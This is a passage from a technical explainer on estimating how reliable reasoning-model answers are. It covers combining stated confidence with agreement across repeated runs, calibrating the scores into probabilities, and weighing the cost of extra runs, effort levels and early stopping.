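| Agreement, eight runs | 0.794 | 0.755 | 0.713 |
| Combined score, two runs | 0.842 | 0.802 | 0.749 |
| Combined score, five runs | 0.868 | 0.815 | 0.764 |
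| Combined score, eight runs | 0.884 | 0.820 | 0.770 |

In science and the humanities, combining agreement with stated confidence over two runs improved on the stated confidence from one run by 6.4 points. About two of those points came from averaging the stated confidence over the two runs, and the rest came from adding agreement. Six more runs added only about two more points.

Combining agreement and stated confidence over two runs also ranked answers better than either signal alone over eight runs, both in the domain averages and on 14 of the 17 tasks. On the other three, GPQA Diamond, AIME and law, the better eight-run signal was ahead by at most 1.4 points.

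The second run improves the confidence score but not the answer. Accuracy in maths was 89.6% with either one or two runs, because choosing randomly between two different answers is no better than taking the first. It rose to 91.9% with eight runs, when a majority could outvote an occasional mistake.

With the same number of runs, stated confidence beat agreement on average in every domain, but not on every task. In law, agreement among eight runs had an AUROC of 0.668, compared with 0.594 for stated confidence. Averaging eight stated confidences instead of using one raised AUROC by only two points, so random variation between runs was not the main problem. The models seem to have been about as confident in their wrong legal answers as in their right ones. Agreement also did better on AIME and, with eight runs, slightly better in physics and engineering.

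Agreement did much better than stated confidence in tests by Zollo and colleagues, which used 100 extra runs per question. A user who does not know which signal is better for a particular model and task can combine them instead of choosing one.

Del and colleagues tested no closed models. Alizadeh and colleagues ran the closest test on one, GPT-5, but reported only accuracy. The method should work on closed models, since it uses only the model's answers and stated confidence, which any interface returns. The size of the gain may differ, because it depends on how much a closed model's answers vary between runs.

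### How much of the gain in maths comes from AIME

The paper's abstract reports a gain of "up to +12" points. This refers to maths, where the AUROC was 12.9 points higher with two combined runs than with one stated confidence. The 12.9 points are an equally weighted average over three tasks, although one has only 60 questions.

| Maths task | Questions | Stated confidence, one run | Combined score, two runs | Gain in points |
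|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro maths | 1,351 | 0.787 | 0.855 | 6.8 |
| GSM8K | 1,319 | 0.687 | 0.777 | 9.0 |
| AIME 2024 and 2025 | 60 | 0.664 | 0.895 | 23.1 |

Without AIME, the average gain in maths is 7.9 points, not much more than the 6.4 in the other two domains. Del and colleagues conclude that the two signals complement each other best in maths, and suggest this may be because reinforcement learning has focused on maths. Most of the evidence for the difference between maths and the other domains comes from 60 competition problems.

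The AIME figures are also unstable. gpt-oss-20b got 95.8% of the problems right, so each of its AUROCs depended on only two or three wrong answers. Its stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.576, with a standard deviation of 0.21 between draws. Some of the gain is real, however, because Qwen3 made about eleven errors and still gained 29 points, though the DeepSeek model gained less than 10 with about twenty errors.

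A weak baseline probably also explains part of the gain. The prompt for the main results asked the models to look for their own hesitation. The researchers note that a simpler prompt substantially improves stated confidence on AIME, which would raise the baseline but might also raise the combined score.

Leaving out AIME also removes the combined score's clear lead over averaging stated confidence across more runs, although the combined score needs only a quarter as many runs. On the other two maths tasks, the combined score averaged 0.816 with two runs, compared with 0.812 for averaged confidence with eight.

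### Why two runs are usually enough

The two-run formula for agreement, where a and b are the rates at which the runs agree on right and wrong answers, gave every tied pair half credit. Suppose stated confidence instead puts the right answer higher in a share d of the tied pairs, with any remaining ties counting as half. If the combined score sorts by agreement first, then

AUROC = a(1 − b) + d · [ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)]

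With a = 0.9 and b = 0.5, the AUROC is 0.45 + 0.5d. If stated confidence were useless within the groups, d would be 0.5 and the AUROC would be 0.70. With d = 0.7, the AUROC would be 0.80. The second run separates many of the pairs, and stated confidence then sorts much of the rest.

The same formula gives a rough estimate for the science tasks. Agreement between two runs had an AUROC of 0.666, so a − b was about 0.33. If the runs agreed on 85% to 95% of right answers, d must have been between 0.72 and 0.77 to produce the combined AUROC of 0.802. Stated confidence averaged over two runs had an AUROC of 0.758 on all pairs, so it seems to have ranked answers about as well within the groups as it did overall, as one would hope of a second signal.

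Additional runs mainly help by separating pairs that are still tied on agreement, and stated confidence already ranks many of those pairs correctly. Del and colleagues also found that the rank correlation between the two signals was low with two runs and rose with more, so later runs added less new information. Some of that rise is probably mechanical, because agreement over two runs has only two possible values, and such a score cannot correlate perfectly with one that has many, even if they share the same information.

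The exact weight hardly matters. With two runs, an answer on which the runs disagree can overtake one on which they agree only if its mean confidence is higher by more than

λ / [2(1 − λ)]

This threshold is 0.5 when the weights are equal and about 0.06 when λ is 0.1. If λ is above two thirds, the threshold exceeds 1 and no reversal is possible. Del and colleagues got nearly the same AUROC across this range, and it fell only when one of the signals had zero weight. A user can keep equal weights and use any labelled questions for calibration instead of tuning the weights.

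### Six ways to get the stated confidence

Del and colleagues compared three instructions to see whether a better prompt could make the second run unnecessary. The first was simply for the model to give a number for its confidence that the final answer was correct. The second was to base the number on the quality of the reasoning, paying attention to errors and unsupported steps. The third, used for the main results, was to treat its answer as fixed and consider its own doubts and hesitations.

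They used each instruction in two ways. In one, the model gave its confidence together with its answer. In the other, the model solved the problem first, and the confidence came from a second pass in which a judge read the whole trace.

| AUROC | Maths | Science | Humanities |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the answer, plain | 0.732 | 0.772 | 0.700 |
| With the answer, quality of reasoning | 0.708 | 0.770 | 0.706 |
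| With the answer, doubts | 0.694 | 0.761 | 0.714 |
| Judge, plain | 0.704 | 0.762 | 0.718 |
| Judge, quality of reasoning | 0.738 | 0.764 | 0.715 |
| Judge, doubts | 0.676 | 0.720 | 0.680 |

A judge that looked for hedging and hesitation did worst in every domain, which fits Gani and colleagues' finding that the wording of a trace is a poor guide to accuracy. Most of the other differences are small, and this test cannot confirm them. The third instruction averages 0.730 in the main results for the same three science subjects, but 0.761 in this comparison. The paper does not explain the gap, which is larger than most of the differences between prompts.

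The plain request is the sensible default because it is the shortest and did best in science and nearly best in maths. The judges need the full trace, so they cannot be used with a closed model that hides it. They also require another pass over a long text, and the best of them improved on the plain request by less than two points in any domain. Asking the question again and combining the signals produced a much larger improvement.

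The published prompts also include an instruction to show reasoning step by step, which some closed models may refuse to follow. Users of closed models should keep only the final part of the prompt, the instruction to give the answer and the confidence on separate lines.

### Using stated confidence to choose the answer

The combined score rates an answer after a majority vote has chosen it. Stated confidence can also influence the vote itself. In the simplest version, each answer gets the sum of the confidences of the runs that gave it, and the highest total wins. If one run answers 1961 with 75% confidence and another answers 1969 with 90%, the vote picks 1969 instead of breaking the tie at random.

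*Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs* (2025) explains why weighting votes can reduce the number of runs needed. If a model is right 60% of the time, an ordinary majority vote needs 40 runs to be right 90% of the time, according to the paper. If every right run counted twice as much as every wrong one, fewer than ten would be enough. With nine runs, for example, four right ones would outweigh five wrong ones, and the model would get at least four right 90% of the time.

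Real confidences rarely differ that much. A correct run at 95% confidence counts only about 1.2 times as much as an incorrect run at 80%. The paper's method therefore rescales the confidences before the vote, with a setting that controls how much they matter relative to the number of votes. At one extreme of this setting, all runs count equally, as in an ordinary majority vote.

In its BrowseComp study (2025), OpenAI gave a closed model up to 64 long browsing runs per question and weighted the votes by stated confidence. BrowseComp tests whether a model can find obscure facts on the web. *BrowseConf* (Ou, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared weighted and ordinary votes on BrowseComp and its Chinese counterpart, using ten runs of two open-weight models.

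| Accuracy | gpt-oss-120b, BrowseComp | gpt-oss-120b, Chinese version | DeepSeek-V3.1, BrowseComp | DeepSeek-V3.1, Chinese version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One run | 33.8% | 38.0% | 29.5% | 51.1% |
| Majority of ten | 47.5% | 50.5% | 36.7% | 59.9% |
| Weighted vote of ten | 52.2% | 53.3% | 38.7% | 59.9% |
| Right at least once in ten | 70.3% | 74.7% | 68.6% | 82.0% |

Most of the improvement came from having ten runs. Weighting added up to 4.7 points for gpt-oss-120b but little or nothing for DeepSeek. The right answer often appeared in at least one run but lost the vote, and the last row shows how much room for improvement this left.

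The stated confidence that improved these votes was badly calibrated. When the models stated 90% to 94% confidence, at most 53% of their answers were right. Yet accuracy was close to zero when stated confidence was below 70%, and more than twice the overall average when it was above 95%. The instructions probably contributed to this pattern, because they required the models to assume that every question had an answer and never to reply that they could not find it. A low number was therefore the only way to report a failed search.

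### Turning the combined score into a probability

The combined score averages two quantities that are not reliable probabilities, and averaging them does not produce one. When two runs disagree, the score can still be as high as 0.75, but in the earlier two-run example, only 32% of answers were right when the runs disagreed. Del and colleagues report only AUROC for this reason, so their results do not measure calibration.

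*On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) measured the calibration of one of the score's two parts, the average stated confidence of the runs that gave the most common answer. The ECE of this average was 0.176 on question sets similar to those in the paper's training data and 0.305 on others. Additional training lowered these figures to 0.097 and 0.182, but outside users cannot train a closed model that way.

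What they can do is collect questions with known answers, calculate the combined score for each, and fit a curve from scores to the share of right answers. Platt scaling fits a curve with two parameters, where s is the score and p the probability that the answer is right:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = A · s + B

Suppose the fit gives A = 8 and B = −6. Question A from the first table, with a score of 0.95, then gets a probability of 83%. Question B gets 65%, C gets 45% and D gets 23%. The order and the AUROC stay the same, but the numbers can now be read as probabilities that the answers are correct. At 45%, the answer to question C is more likely wrong than right, even though the run that produced it stated 95% confidence.

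Isotonic regression does not assume a particular curve. It requires only that the probability never fall as the score rises, and it merges neighbouring scores that break this rule. Here is a simplified example with 200 labelled questions, sorted into five groups:

| Combined score | Questions | Right | Share right | After merging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.60 | 30 | 6 | 20% | 20% |
| 0.61–0.75 | 30 | 12 | 40% | 40% |
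| 0.76–0.90 | 40 | 30 | 75% | 73% |
| 0.91–0.95 | 50 | 36 | 72% | 73% |
| Above 0.95 | 50 | 46 | 92% | 92% |

The fourth group did slightly worse than the third, so the method pools them and assigns both their combined accuracy of 66/90, or 73%. These percentages are still rough. In a group of 30 with 40% right, the standard error is about 9 percentage points.

Merging confidence levels can remove distinctions that a user needs. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) applied Platt scaling and isotonic regression to the stated confidence of eleven small models on two tasks. Platt scaling kept every distinct level, while isotonic regression reduced an average of about 20 levels to five, and in the worst cases to one. Platt scaling is safer for someone who wants to check the twenty most doubtful answers, because large groups of tied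 answers make it impossible to pick exactly twenty.

Recent evidence suggests that such corrections work on closed models, though it covers only stated confidence from a single run. In *Pinocchio*, Hayes, Pal and colleagues (2026) collected answers from seven models, five of them closed, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6. Platt scaling lowered the ECE of stated confidence from 0.299 to 0.034, while the AUROC stayed at 0.610. The Brier score after the correction was 0.232, only slightly better than the 0.25 from always stating 50%. The corrected probabilities matched overall accuracy much more closely but were still little help in telling right answers from wrong ones. It therefore makes sense to combine the signals first and calibrate afterwards.

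With more labelled data, a separate model can learn to estimate the chance that an answer is right. Hayes and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model to do this from the question and the answer. On held-out questions, its AUROC was 0.863 with labels identifying the benchmark and the model that had answered, and 0.813 without them. They did not compare it with a combined score from repeated runs of the same closed models, so it is not clear which would do better.

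### Why the mapping has to match the model, effort and task

A mapping can be wrong on a new task even if the signal is just as good there. In the earlier example, 70 of 100 answers were right, and two runs agreed on 90% of the right answers and 50% of the wrong ones, so an answer they agreed on had an 81% chance of being right. On a harder task with the same agreement rates but only 40 right answers out of 100, the runs agree on 36 right answers and 30 wrong ones, so the chance is 55%. The AUROC is 0.70 on both tasks, but a user who kept the first mapping would be 26 points too confident whenever the runs agreed.

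*From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (Ma, Schell and colleagues, 2026) shows that a transferred mapping can make calibration worse. With isotonic regression, a mapping fitted to Llama 3.1 8B on GSM8K lowered the same model's ECE on a harder version of the test by 0.209, but transferring a mapping from the harder questions to the easier ones raised ECE by 0.189. These results come from open-weight models' token probabilities on maths questions, so the sizes of the errors will not carry over to the combined score.

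Applying one model's mapping to another was riskier. On GSM8K, a parametric mapping fitted to Qwen3-4B raised Llama's ECE by 0.658, from 0.166 to about 0.82. That matches Llama's accuracy, as it would if every answer were given almost zero confidence. Qwen's token probabilities needed a strong downward correction, which was far too strong for Llama.

A new version of a model may also need a new mapping. In tests by ffrench-Constant and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 had similar accuracy (74.5% and 76.0%), but the ECE of their stated confidence was 0.141 and 0.069, respectively. The results for o3-mini and gpt-oss-20b suggest that changing the effort setting can also shift both agreement and stated confidence.

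Refitting takes few labels. Ma, Schell and colleagues saw substantial improvements with 50 examples. Harder questions required fewer, because a small random sample of easy ones contains few of the errors that reveal overconfidence. Hayes and colleagues used 100 labelled answers to adapt their estimator to each of four models it had not seen in training, and ECE fell from between 0.21 and 0.30 to about 0.08 or less. But if a model is right 95% of the time, 100 labelled answers contain only about five errors, so the low end of the curve will be poorly estimated. Adding hard questions to the sample helps by supplying more errors, but the user must then weight the results to match the normal mix of questions.

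Some changes in the task damage the ranking, which no mapping can repair. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) compared questions that have one right answer with versions that accept any of several, using GPT-4.1 and four open-weight ordinary models. It scored each signal by how much the remaining answers improved when the least confident ones were rejected, with 0 for random rejection and 1 for perfect rejection. When several answers were acceptable, the score for stated confidence fell from 0.611 to 0.262, and the score for a measure of consistency between runs fell from 0.511 to 0.386. Runs that give different right answers look like disagreement, which is another reason to phrase a question so that only one answer can be right.

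## What repeated runs cost and how to spend a limited budget

Del and colleagues found that a second run improves the ranking of answers far more than the next six runs do. But each run generates a new trace, and the user pays for all of it, including the hidden part. Whether even a second run is worth buying depends on its cost and how much harm an undetected error would do.

### The price of a run

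The cost of running one question K times is

cost = K · [input tokens · input price + (reasoning tokens + answer tokens) · output price]

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all charge the output price for hidden reasoning. OpenAI's developer guide *Reasoning models* states this, and Google Cloud's *Cost of building and deploying AI models in Agent Platform* labels the output price "response and reasoning". Anthropic's *Steering thinking* says that users pay for the full thinking whether the interface returns a summary or an empty field, and that the summary is free. The same guide describes a thinking_tokens field that gives the number of thinking tokens in each response, so Claude users don't have to estimate it from the length of the visible answer.

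At $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, a run with 500 input tokens, 15,000 hidden reasoning tokens and 300 answer tokens costs $0.001 for input and $0.153 for output. The total is about $0.154 per run, or $1.54 for ten runs, and the hidden reasoning accounts for more than 97% of it. An ordinary model at the same prices that wrote only the 300-token answer would cost $0.004 per run, or $0.04 for ten.

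The table uses the same token counts and the standard prices at the start of December 2026, taken from the Google Cloud page, OpenAI's *Flagship models* and Anthropic's *Pricing*. Real counts will differ between models.

| Model | Price per million tokens, input / output | One run | Ten runs | 500 questions, two runs each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | $0.10 / $0.50 | $0.008 | $0.08 | $7.70 |
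| GPT-6.2 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 | $2 / $10 | $0.154 | $1.54 | $154 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | $4 / $20 | $0.308 | $3.08 | $308 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 | $8 / $40 | $0.616 | $6.16 | $616 |

The last column is the price of a labelled set for turning scores into probabilities. A smaller set is cheaper but gives a less precise estimate of how often the doubtful answers are right. In the earlier two-run example, the runs disagreed on 22% of questions, and 32% of the answers to those questions were right. With 500 labelled questions, that 32% is based on 110 answers and has a standard error of about 4 points. With 100 questions, it is based on 22 answers and the standard error is about 10 points.

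Asking for a stated confidence in the same turn adds a few output tokens, which cost almost nothing. Asking in a later turn costs more, because Anthropic charges input rates for any earlier thinking that stays in context. On Claude Sonnet 5.5, 15,000 thinking tokens cost about $0.03 as input, not counting any new reasoning about the confidence.

### How long the hidden reasoning is

Fifteen thousand tokens is a realistic estimate for a hard problem but too high for most questions. *Think Just Enough* (Kim, Lee and Kim, 2026) measured three open-weight reasoning models with 32 billion parameters. The models averaged 2,600 to 3,900 output tokens on MATH-500, 5,700 to 7,500 on GPQA Diamond and 12,200 to 14,900 on AIME 2025. At 3,000 reasoning tokens per run, ten runs in the $2 and $10 example cost $0.34 instead of $1.54.

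There is little public data on the latest closed models. Willison's (2026) blog post *GPT‑6.2 Astra and GPT‑6.2 Sol* gives the cost of asking each model to draw a pelican on a bicycle. Dividing those costs by the output price gives approximate token counts, which include the code for the drawing.

| Effort | GPT-6.2 Astra: cost | Output tokens | GPT-6.2 Sol: cost | Output tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
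| High | 11.55¢ | 2,900 | 2.41¢ | 2,400 |
| Extra high | 17.70¢ | 4,400 | 6.74¢ | 6,700 |
| Maximum | 88.71¢ | 22,200 | 13.69¢ | 13,700 |

One drawing per setting can't establish a typical length, but it shows how much the effort setting can affect length. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* advertises better results on demanding tasks with fewer output tokens. On this prompt, GPT-6.2 Astra used fewer tokens than the older GPT-6 Astra at high and extra high effort, but at maximum effort it used about 22,200 tokens, compared with 12,600 for the older model. A user should run 20 or 30 real questions and read the token counts from the responses before setting a budget.

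A cap on output tokens limits the bill, but OpenAI warns that a response may reach the cap before the model has written any visible answer, and the user still pays for the reasoning. It suggests starting with at least 25,000 tokens for reasoning and the answer. Dropping truncated runs also distorts the agreement score. Long traces end in wrong answers more often than short ones, so the remaining runs will look too consistent. Counting a truncated run as a disagreement is safer.

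### How long the user has to wait

Parallel runs cost the same as sequential ones, but take only as long as the slowest run. Suppose each run has a 90% chance of taking one minute and a 10% chance of taking five. A single run then takes 1.4 minutes on average. With two parallel runs, the chance that at least one is slow is 19%, and the average wait is about 1.8 minutes. With ten, the chance is 65% and the average wait is 3.6 minutes. Ten sequential runs would take 14 minutes on average.

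Stopping once most of the runs have returned has the same problem as dropping truncated runs, because the slow ones are more likely to be wrong. It may not save money either. Google normally charges only for successful requests, but since November 13, 2026 it has also charged for Gemini 4 completions of more than 32,000 tokens when the request times out.

Anthropic's fast mode produces up to 2.5 times as many tokens per second at twice the price. For the price of one fast run, a user could instead do two standard runs in parallel and compare the answers.

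### Batch discounts and cached input

A user who can wait for hours can save money without changing the confidence estimate, because the discounted runs use the same model and settings. Anthropic takes 50% off input and output tokens for requests sent through its Batch API, which processes them in the background. Google offers the same discount, and so does OpenAI, according to its *GPT-6 Astra* model page. OpenAI also takes 30% off eligible background requests with a two-hour window and 40% off those with an eight-hour window.

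Batches work especially well for the labelled set because nobody is waiting for those answers. They cut the cost of the 500-question set on Claude Sonnet 5.5 from $154 to $77. They work less well for methods that decide after each run whether to do another, because each decision means waiting for another batch. A reasonable compromise is to use two rounds, running every question once in the first and rerunning only selected questions in the second.

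Caching lets later requests reuse a prompt that the provider has already processed, at a fraction of the input price. It saves almost nothing on a 500-token question, where input is less than 1% of the cost, but it matters when every run includes a long document. With a 100,000-token document on GPT-6.2 Sol, ten runs cost about $3.53, of which $2.00 is input. Writing the document to the cache costs $0.25 and each of the other nine runs reads it for $0.01, so the total falls to $1.87. Claude Sonnet 5.5 has the same rates for its shortest-lived cache.

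A request can read from the cache only what an earlier request stored, so ten requests sent at once may all be billed at the full input price. On Claude models, the runs must also use the same effort setting to share the cache. In Anthropic's example, lowering the effort between requests made the API store all 3,546 cached tokens again instead of reading them.

### A second run only where confidence is low

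Users can save on second runs by buying them only for answers with low stated confidence. There seem to be no published measurements of this rule for reasoning models, but a simple calculation shows what it gives up. Let b again be the rate at which a second run repeats a wrong answer. For any group of answers,

cost per error found = cost of a run / [share of answers that are wrong · (1 − b)]

Suppose a model gets 70 of 100 answers right. It states a confidence of at least 90% for 60 of the answers, and 10 of those are wrong. Of the other 40, 20 are wrong. Let b be 0.5, and suppose each run costs $0.154.

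| Questions run again | Extra cost | Errors found | Cost per error found |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 | $15.40 | 15 | $1.03 |
| The 40 with low confidence | $6.16 | 10 | $0.62 |
| The 60 with high confidence | $9.24 | 5 | $1.85 |

The rule saves 60% of the second runs and finds the errors that are easiest to catch, but it misses the ten confident ones. It triggers few second runs when a model is confident about nearly everything, as GPT-5.6 Sol was on research questions.

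The rule can also waste runs. If someone will check every low-confidence answer by hand anyway, a second run on those answers changes nothing. It would be more useful on the confident answers, which the user would otherwise accept unchecked. At $1.85 each, the five errors found there are probably still cheaper than five found by a person, although confident errors may repeat more often than others, which would raise the cost per error found.

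Errors are expensive to find when a model is highly accurate. *Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge* (2025) argues that for a model that solves 98% of MATH-500 problems in one pass, extra runs are redundant on most problems. This is mostly true if the runs are meant to improve the answers. Using them to find the remaining 2% costs $15.40 per error at the same b, which may be worth paying for a drug calculation but not for a quiz.

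When only some questions are rerun, only those have an agreement score. The user therefore needs two calibration curves, one for the stated confidence on questions run once and another for the combined score on questions run twice. The user can fit both curves on a labelled set with two runs per question.

### Stopping once the answers agree

Adaptive methods run a question repeatedly and stop when further runs seem unlikely to change the vote. *Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge* reports that the best-known early method, Adaptive-Consistency (2023), used up to 7.9 times fewer runs and lost less than 0.1% accuracy. *CGES* (Aghazadeh, Ghasemi and colleagues, 2025) uses the model's confidence to update a probability for each candidate answer after every run, and stops when one answer's probability is high enough. Averaged over five benchmarks, this cut the number of runs from 16.0 to 6.7,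 with accuracy within 0.4 points of the full vote.

In a majority vote over three runs, a user can skip the third run if the first two agree, because it cannot change the result. Suppose each run independently has an 80% chance of giving the right answer and otherwise gives the same wrong one. The first two runs then disagree 32% of the time, so the user needs 2.32 runs on average instead of three. The majority answer is right 89.6% of the time either way.

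Stopping after two matching runs doesn't change the majority answer, but the user loses information about confidence. When the first two runs agree, the answer is right 94% of the time. A third run would split that group into unanimous answers, which are right 98% of the time, and two-to-one answers, which are right 80% of the time. The loss is smaller in practice than in this example, because a real model would repeat many of its errors on the third run.

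The published savings mostly measure how well a method preserves the vote's accuracy, so they are little help in estimating this loss. Statistical guarantees have the same limit. *Adaptive Self-Consistency* (2026) describes one method that certifies that an answer has an absolute majority and another that certifies that it is the single most common answer. Both certify the answer the model would give most often, which may be wrong. They can also need many runs when two answers are close, because halving the gap between them roughly quadruples the number of runs required.

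Savings in runs also overstate savings in money, because questions that produce disagreement tend to produce long traces. Suppose 80% of questions are easy, take 5,000 tokens per run and stop after two runs, while the other 20% take 30,000 tokens per run and reach the limit of ten. Compared with running every question ten times, the average number of runs falls by 64%, from 10 to 3.6, but the average number of tokens falls by only 32%, from 100,000 to 68,000. Savings measured on models with short outputs may therefore not hold for reasoning models. For example, Kim, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware Adaptive Self-Consistency for Efficient Sampling in LLM Reasoning*, report up to 70% lower cost on GSM8K with no loss of accuracy, but they used Gemma 3 4B, an ordinary model rather than a reasoning model.

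A stopping rule that uses only final answers works with any closed model. One such rule stops sampling when a fixed number of the most recent answers all agree. *Strategic Self-Consistency* (2026) surveys several methods that need more access. The one tested on Gemma relies on token probabilities, and another uses a trained network to judge the reasoning paths, so neither works when the provider withholds that information. The survey also describes methods that divide one budget among many questions, with more runs for the uncertain ones, which suits a user with a large batch.

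*Self-Consistency from Only Two Samples* (2026) makes the first two runs different. In one, the model reasons in words, and in the other it writes a program that computes the answer. Agreement between the two should be stronger evidence that the answer is correct than agreement between two similar runs, so sampling can stop sooner. This advantage is less certain when the reasoning is hidden, because the model may solve the problem the same way in both traces and then write a program that reproduces its result.

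### Cheaper runs as substitutes

At the token counts in the first table, one run of Claude Fable 5.2 costs as much as 80 runs of Claude Haiku 5.5. Taking the answer from Fable and using repeated Haiku runs to measure agreement would be much cheaper, but the score would describe Haiku's uncertainty. If Fable answers 1969 nearly every time and Haiku is split evenly between 1961 and 1969, ten Haiku runs will suggest about 50% confidence in Fable's stable answer.

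A cheap model can still be a useful check if the user measures how it behaves. Suppose Haiku agrees with 70% of Fable's right answers and 30% of its wrong ones, while another Fable run agrees with 90% and 50%. By the two-run formula, both checks have an AUROC of 0.70. On 100 questions of which Fable gets 70 right, the checks would compare as follows:

| Check | Cost of 100 runs | Errors flagged, of 30 | Right answers flagged, of 70 |
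|---|---|---|---|
| Another Fable run | $61.60 | 15 | 7 |
| One Haiku run | $0.77 | 21 | 21 |

Haiku saves about $61 and flags more of the errors, but someone has to check 42 answers instead of 22. These agreement rates are invented. There seem to be no published tests of such substitutes for reasoning models, so the user has to measure the real rates on labelled questions.

Extra runs at lower effort are a milder version of the same substitution. The weights are the same, so facts the model never learned will be missing at both levels. But a low-effort run may disagree only because it stopped before solving the problem, which is no reason to doubt the high-effort answer. Del and colleagues found that agreement was a better signal at low effort, but only for the low-effort answers, so their result doesn't show that low-effort runs can be used to estimate confidence in a high-effort answer.

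Switching reasoning off, where the interface allows it, is cheaper still. In the opening example, ten answers without reasoning cost about a quarter as much as one answer with it. Podolak and Verma got a good ranking from ten such answers, but they were ranking the unreasoned answers, not a reasoned one. Whichever substitute the user chooses, its answers should count as a separate signal with its own calibration, not as extra votes in the original agreement score.

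### Stopping a run when the model is confident

The methods so far reduce the number of runs. Kim, Lee and Kim instead shorten each run by stopping it once the model's stated confidence is high enough. The system prompt tells the model to rate its confidence as it reasons, using ten labelled classes. Whenever the model writes "Wait", which often marks the start of a check or a new approach, the program pauses generation and has the model output a class. If the class is "Almost certain", the program inserts the marker that ends the reasoning, and the model gives its answer. If the model produces this marker itself at a lower confidence, the program replaces it with "Wait" and the reasoning continues.

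| Average over five question sets | Accuracy: full run | Stopped early | Tokens: full run | Stopped early |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 76.8% | 79.2% | 9,260 | 7,512 |
| Qwen3-32B | 80.3% | 81.3% | 8,148 | 6,624 |
| R1-Distill-32B | 66.8% | 67.4% | 7,057 | 5,387 |

The runs were 19% to 24% shorter, with no loss of average accuracy. The gains in accuracy are less certain than the reductions in length. Two points of QwQ's 2.4-point gain come from AIME 2024, which has only 30 problems. On that set, the program also interrupted each trace about 55 times to get a confidence estimate, which takes extra computation. Lowering the threshold by one class shortened the runs by only another 3% and cut accuracy from 76.7% to 70.0%.

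Kim, Lee and Kim point out that many other ways of shortening reasoning rely on internal signals that closed models don't provide. Their method doesn't need these signals, but the program running it has to detect a word in the trace, pause generation, insert text and then end the reasoning. It can't do any of this when the interface returns only a finished answer and perhaps an encrypted block. A token cap can't replace this method because it cuts the run off without making the model answer.

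The closest option to early stopping on a closed model is to instruct it to stop reasoning when it is almost certain, which leaves the decision to the model. Anthropic suggests similar instructions, such as telling Claude to answer without deliberating, but warns that the effect can depend on exact wording and that one of them doesn't reliably work on Haiku 5.5. The effort setting is more dependable but can't adapt to a particular trace. In tests with prompts for low, medium and high amounts of reasoning, Kim, Lee and Kim found that early stopping came close to the accuracy of the best manual setting with far fewer tokens.

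Early stopping may also make the stated confidence less useful. If nearly every run ends when the model reaches "Almost certain", nearly every answer has the same confidence, and the user can no longer use it to rank the answers. The time taken to reach that level might still carry some information. The paper reports accuracy and length but not how well confidence ranked the final answers, so this is untested.

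### Another run or more effort

A user who can afford more tokens can run the model again or use higher effort for a single run. In Willison's drawing test, one GPT-6.2 Sol run at maximum effort cost about as much as two at extra high. One GPT-6.2 Astra run at maximum effort cost as much as five at extra high. The relative price of the two options therefore depends heavily on the model, and probably on the question.

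More reasoning effort mainly improves accuracy, while a second run gives a better estimate of which answers are right. If nobody will act on the confidence estimate, the money should go to reasoning effort.

If someone will use the confidence score to decide which answers to check, the useful comparison is how many errors remain after checking. Suppose a person can check and correct 20 of 100 answers. With two runs at lower effort, 20 answers are wrong and the combined score puts 14 of them among the 20 most doubtful, which leaves six errors. With one run at higher effort, only 15 answers are wrong, but stated confidence puts just eight of them among the 20 most doubtful, which leaves seven. The two runs therefore leave one fewer error after checking, though they would leave five more without it.

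These numbers are also invented, but a user can replace them with real ones by running the labelled set twice at the lower effort level and once at the higher one. On GPT-6.2 Sol at batch prices, two lower-effort runs of 500 questions cost about $77 if the traces average 15,000 tokens, and one run at an effort level that doubles the trace length costs about the same. For anyone who plans to send the model tens of thousands of questions, this is a small expense for finding out which option works better.
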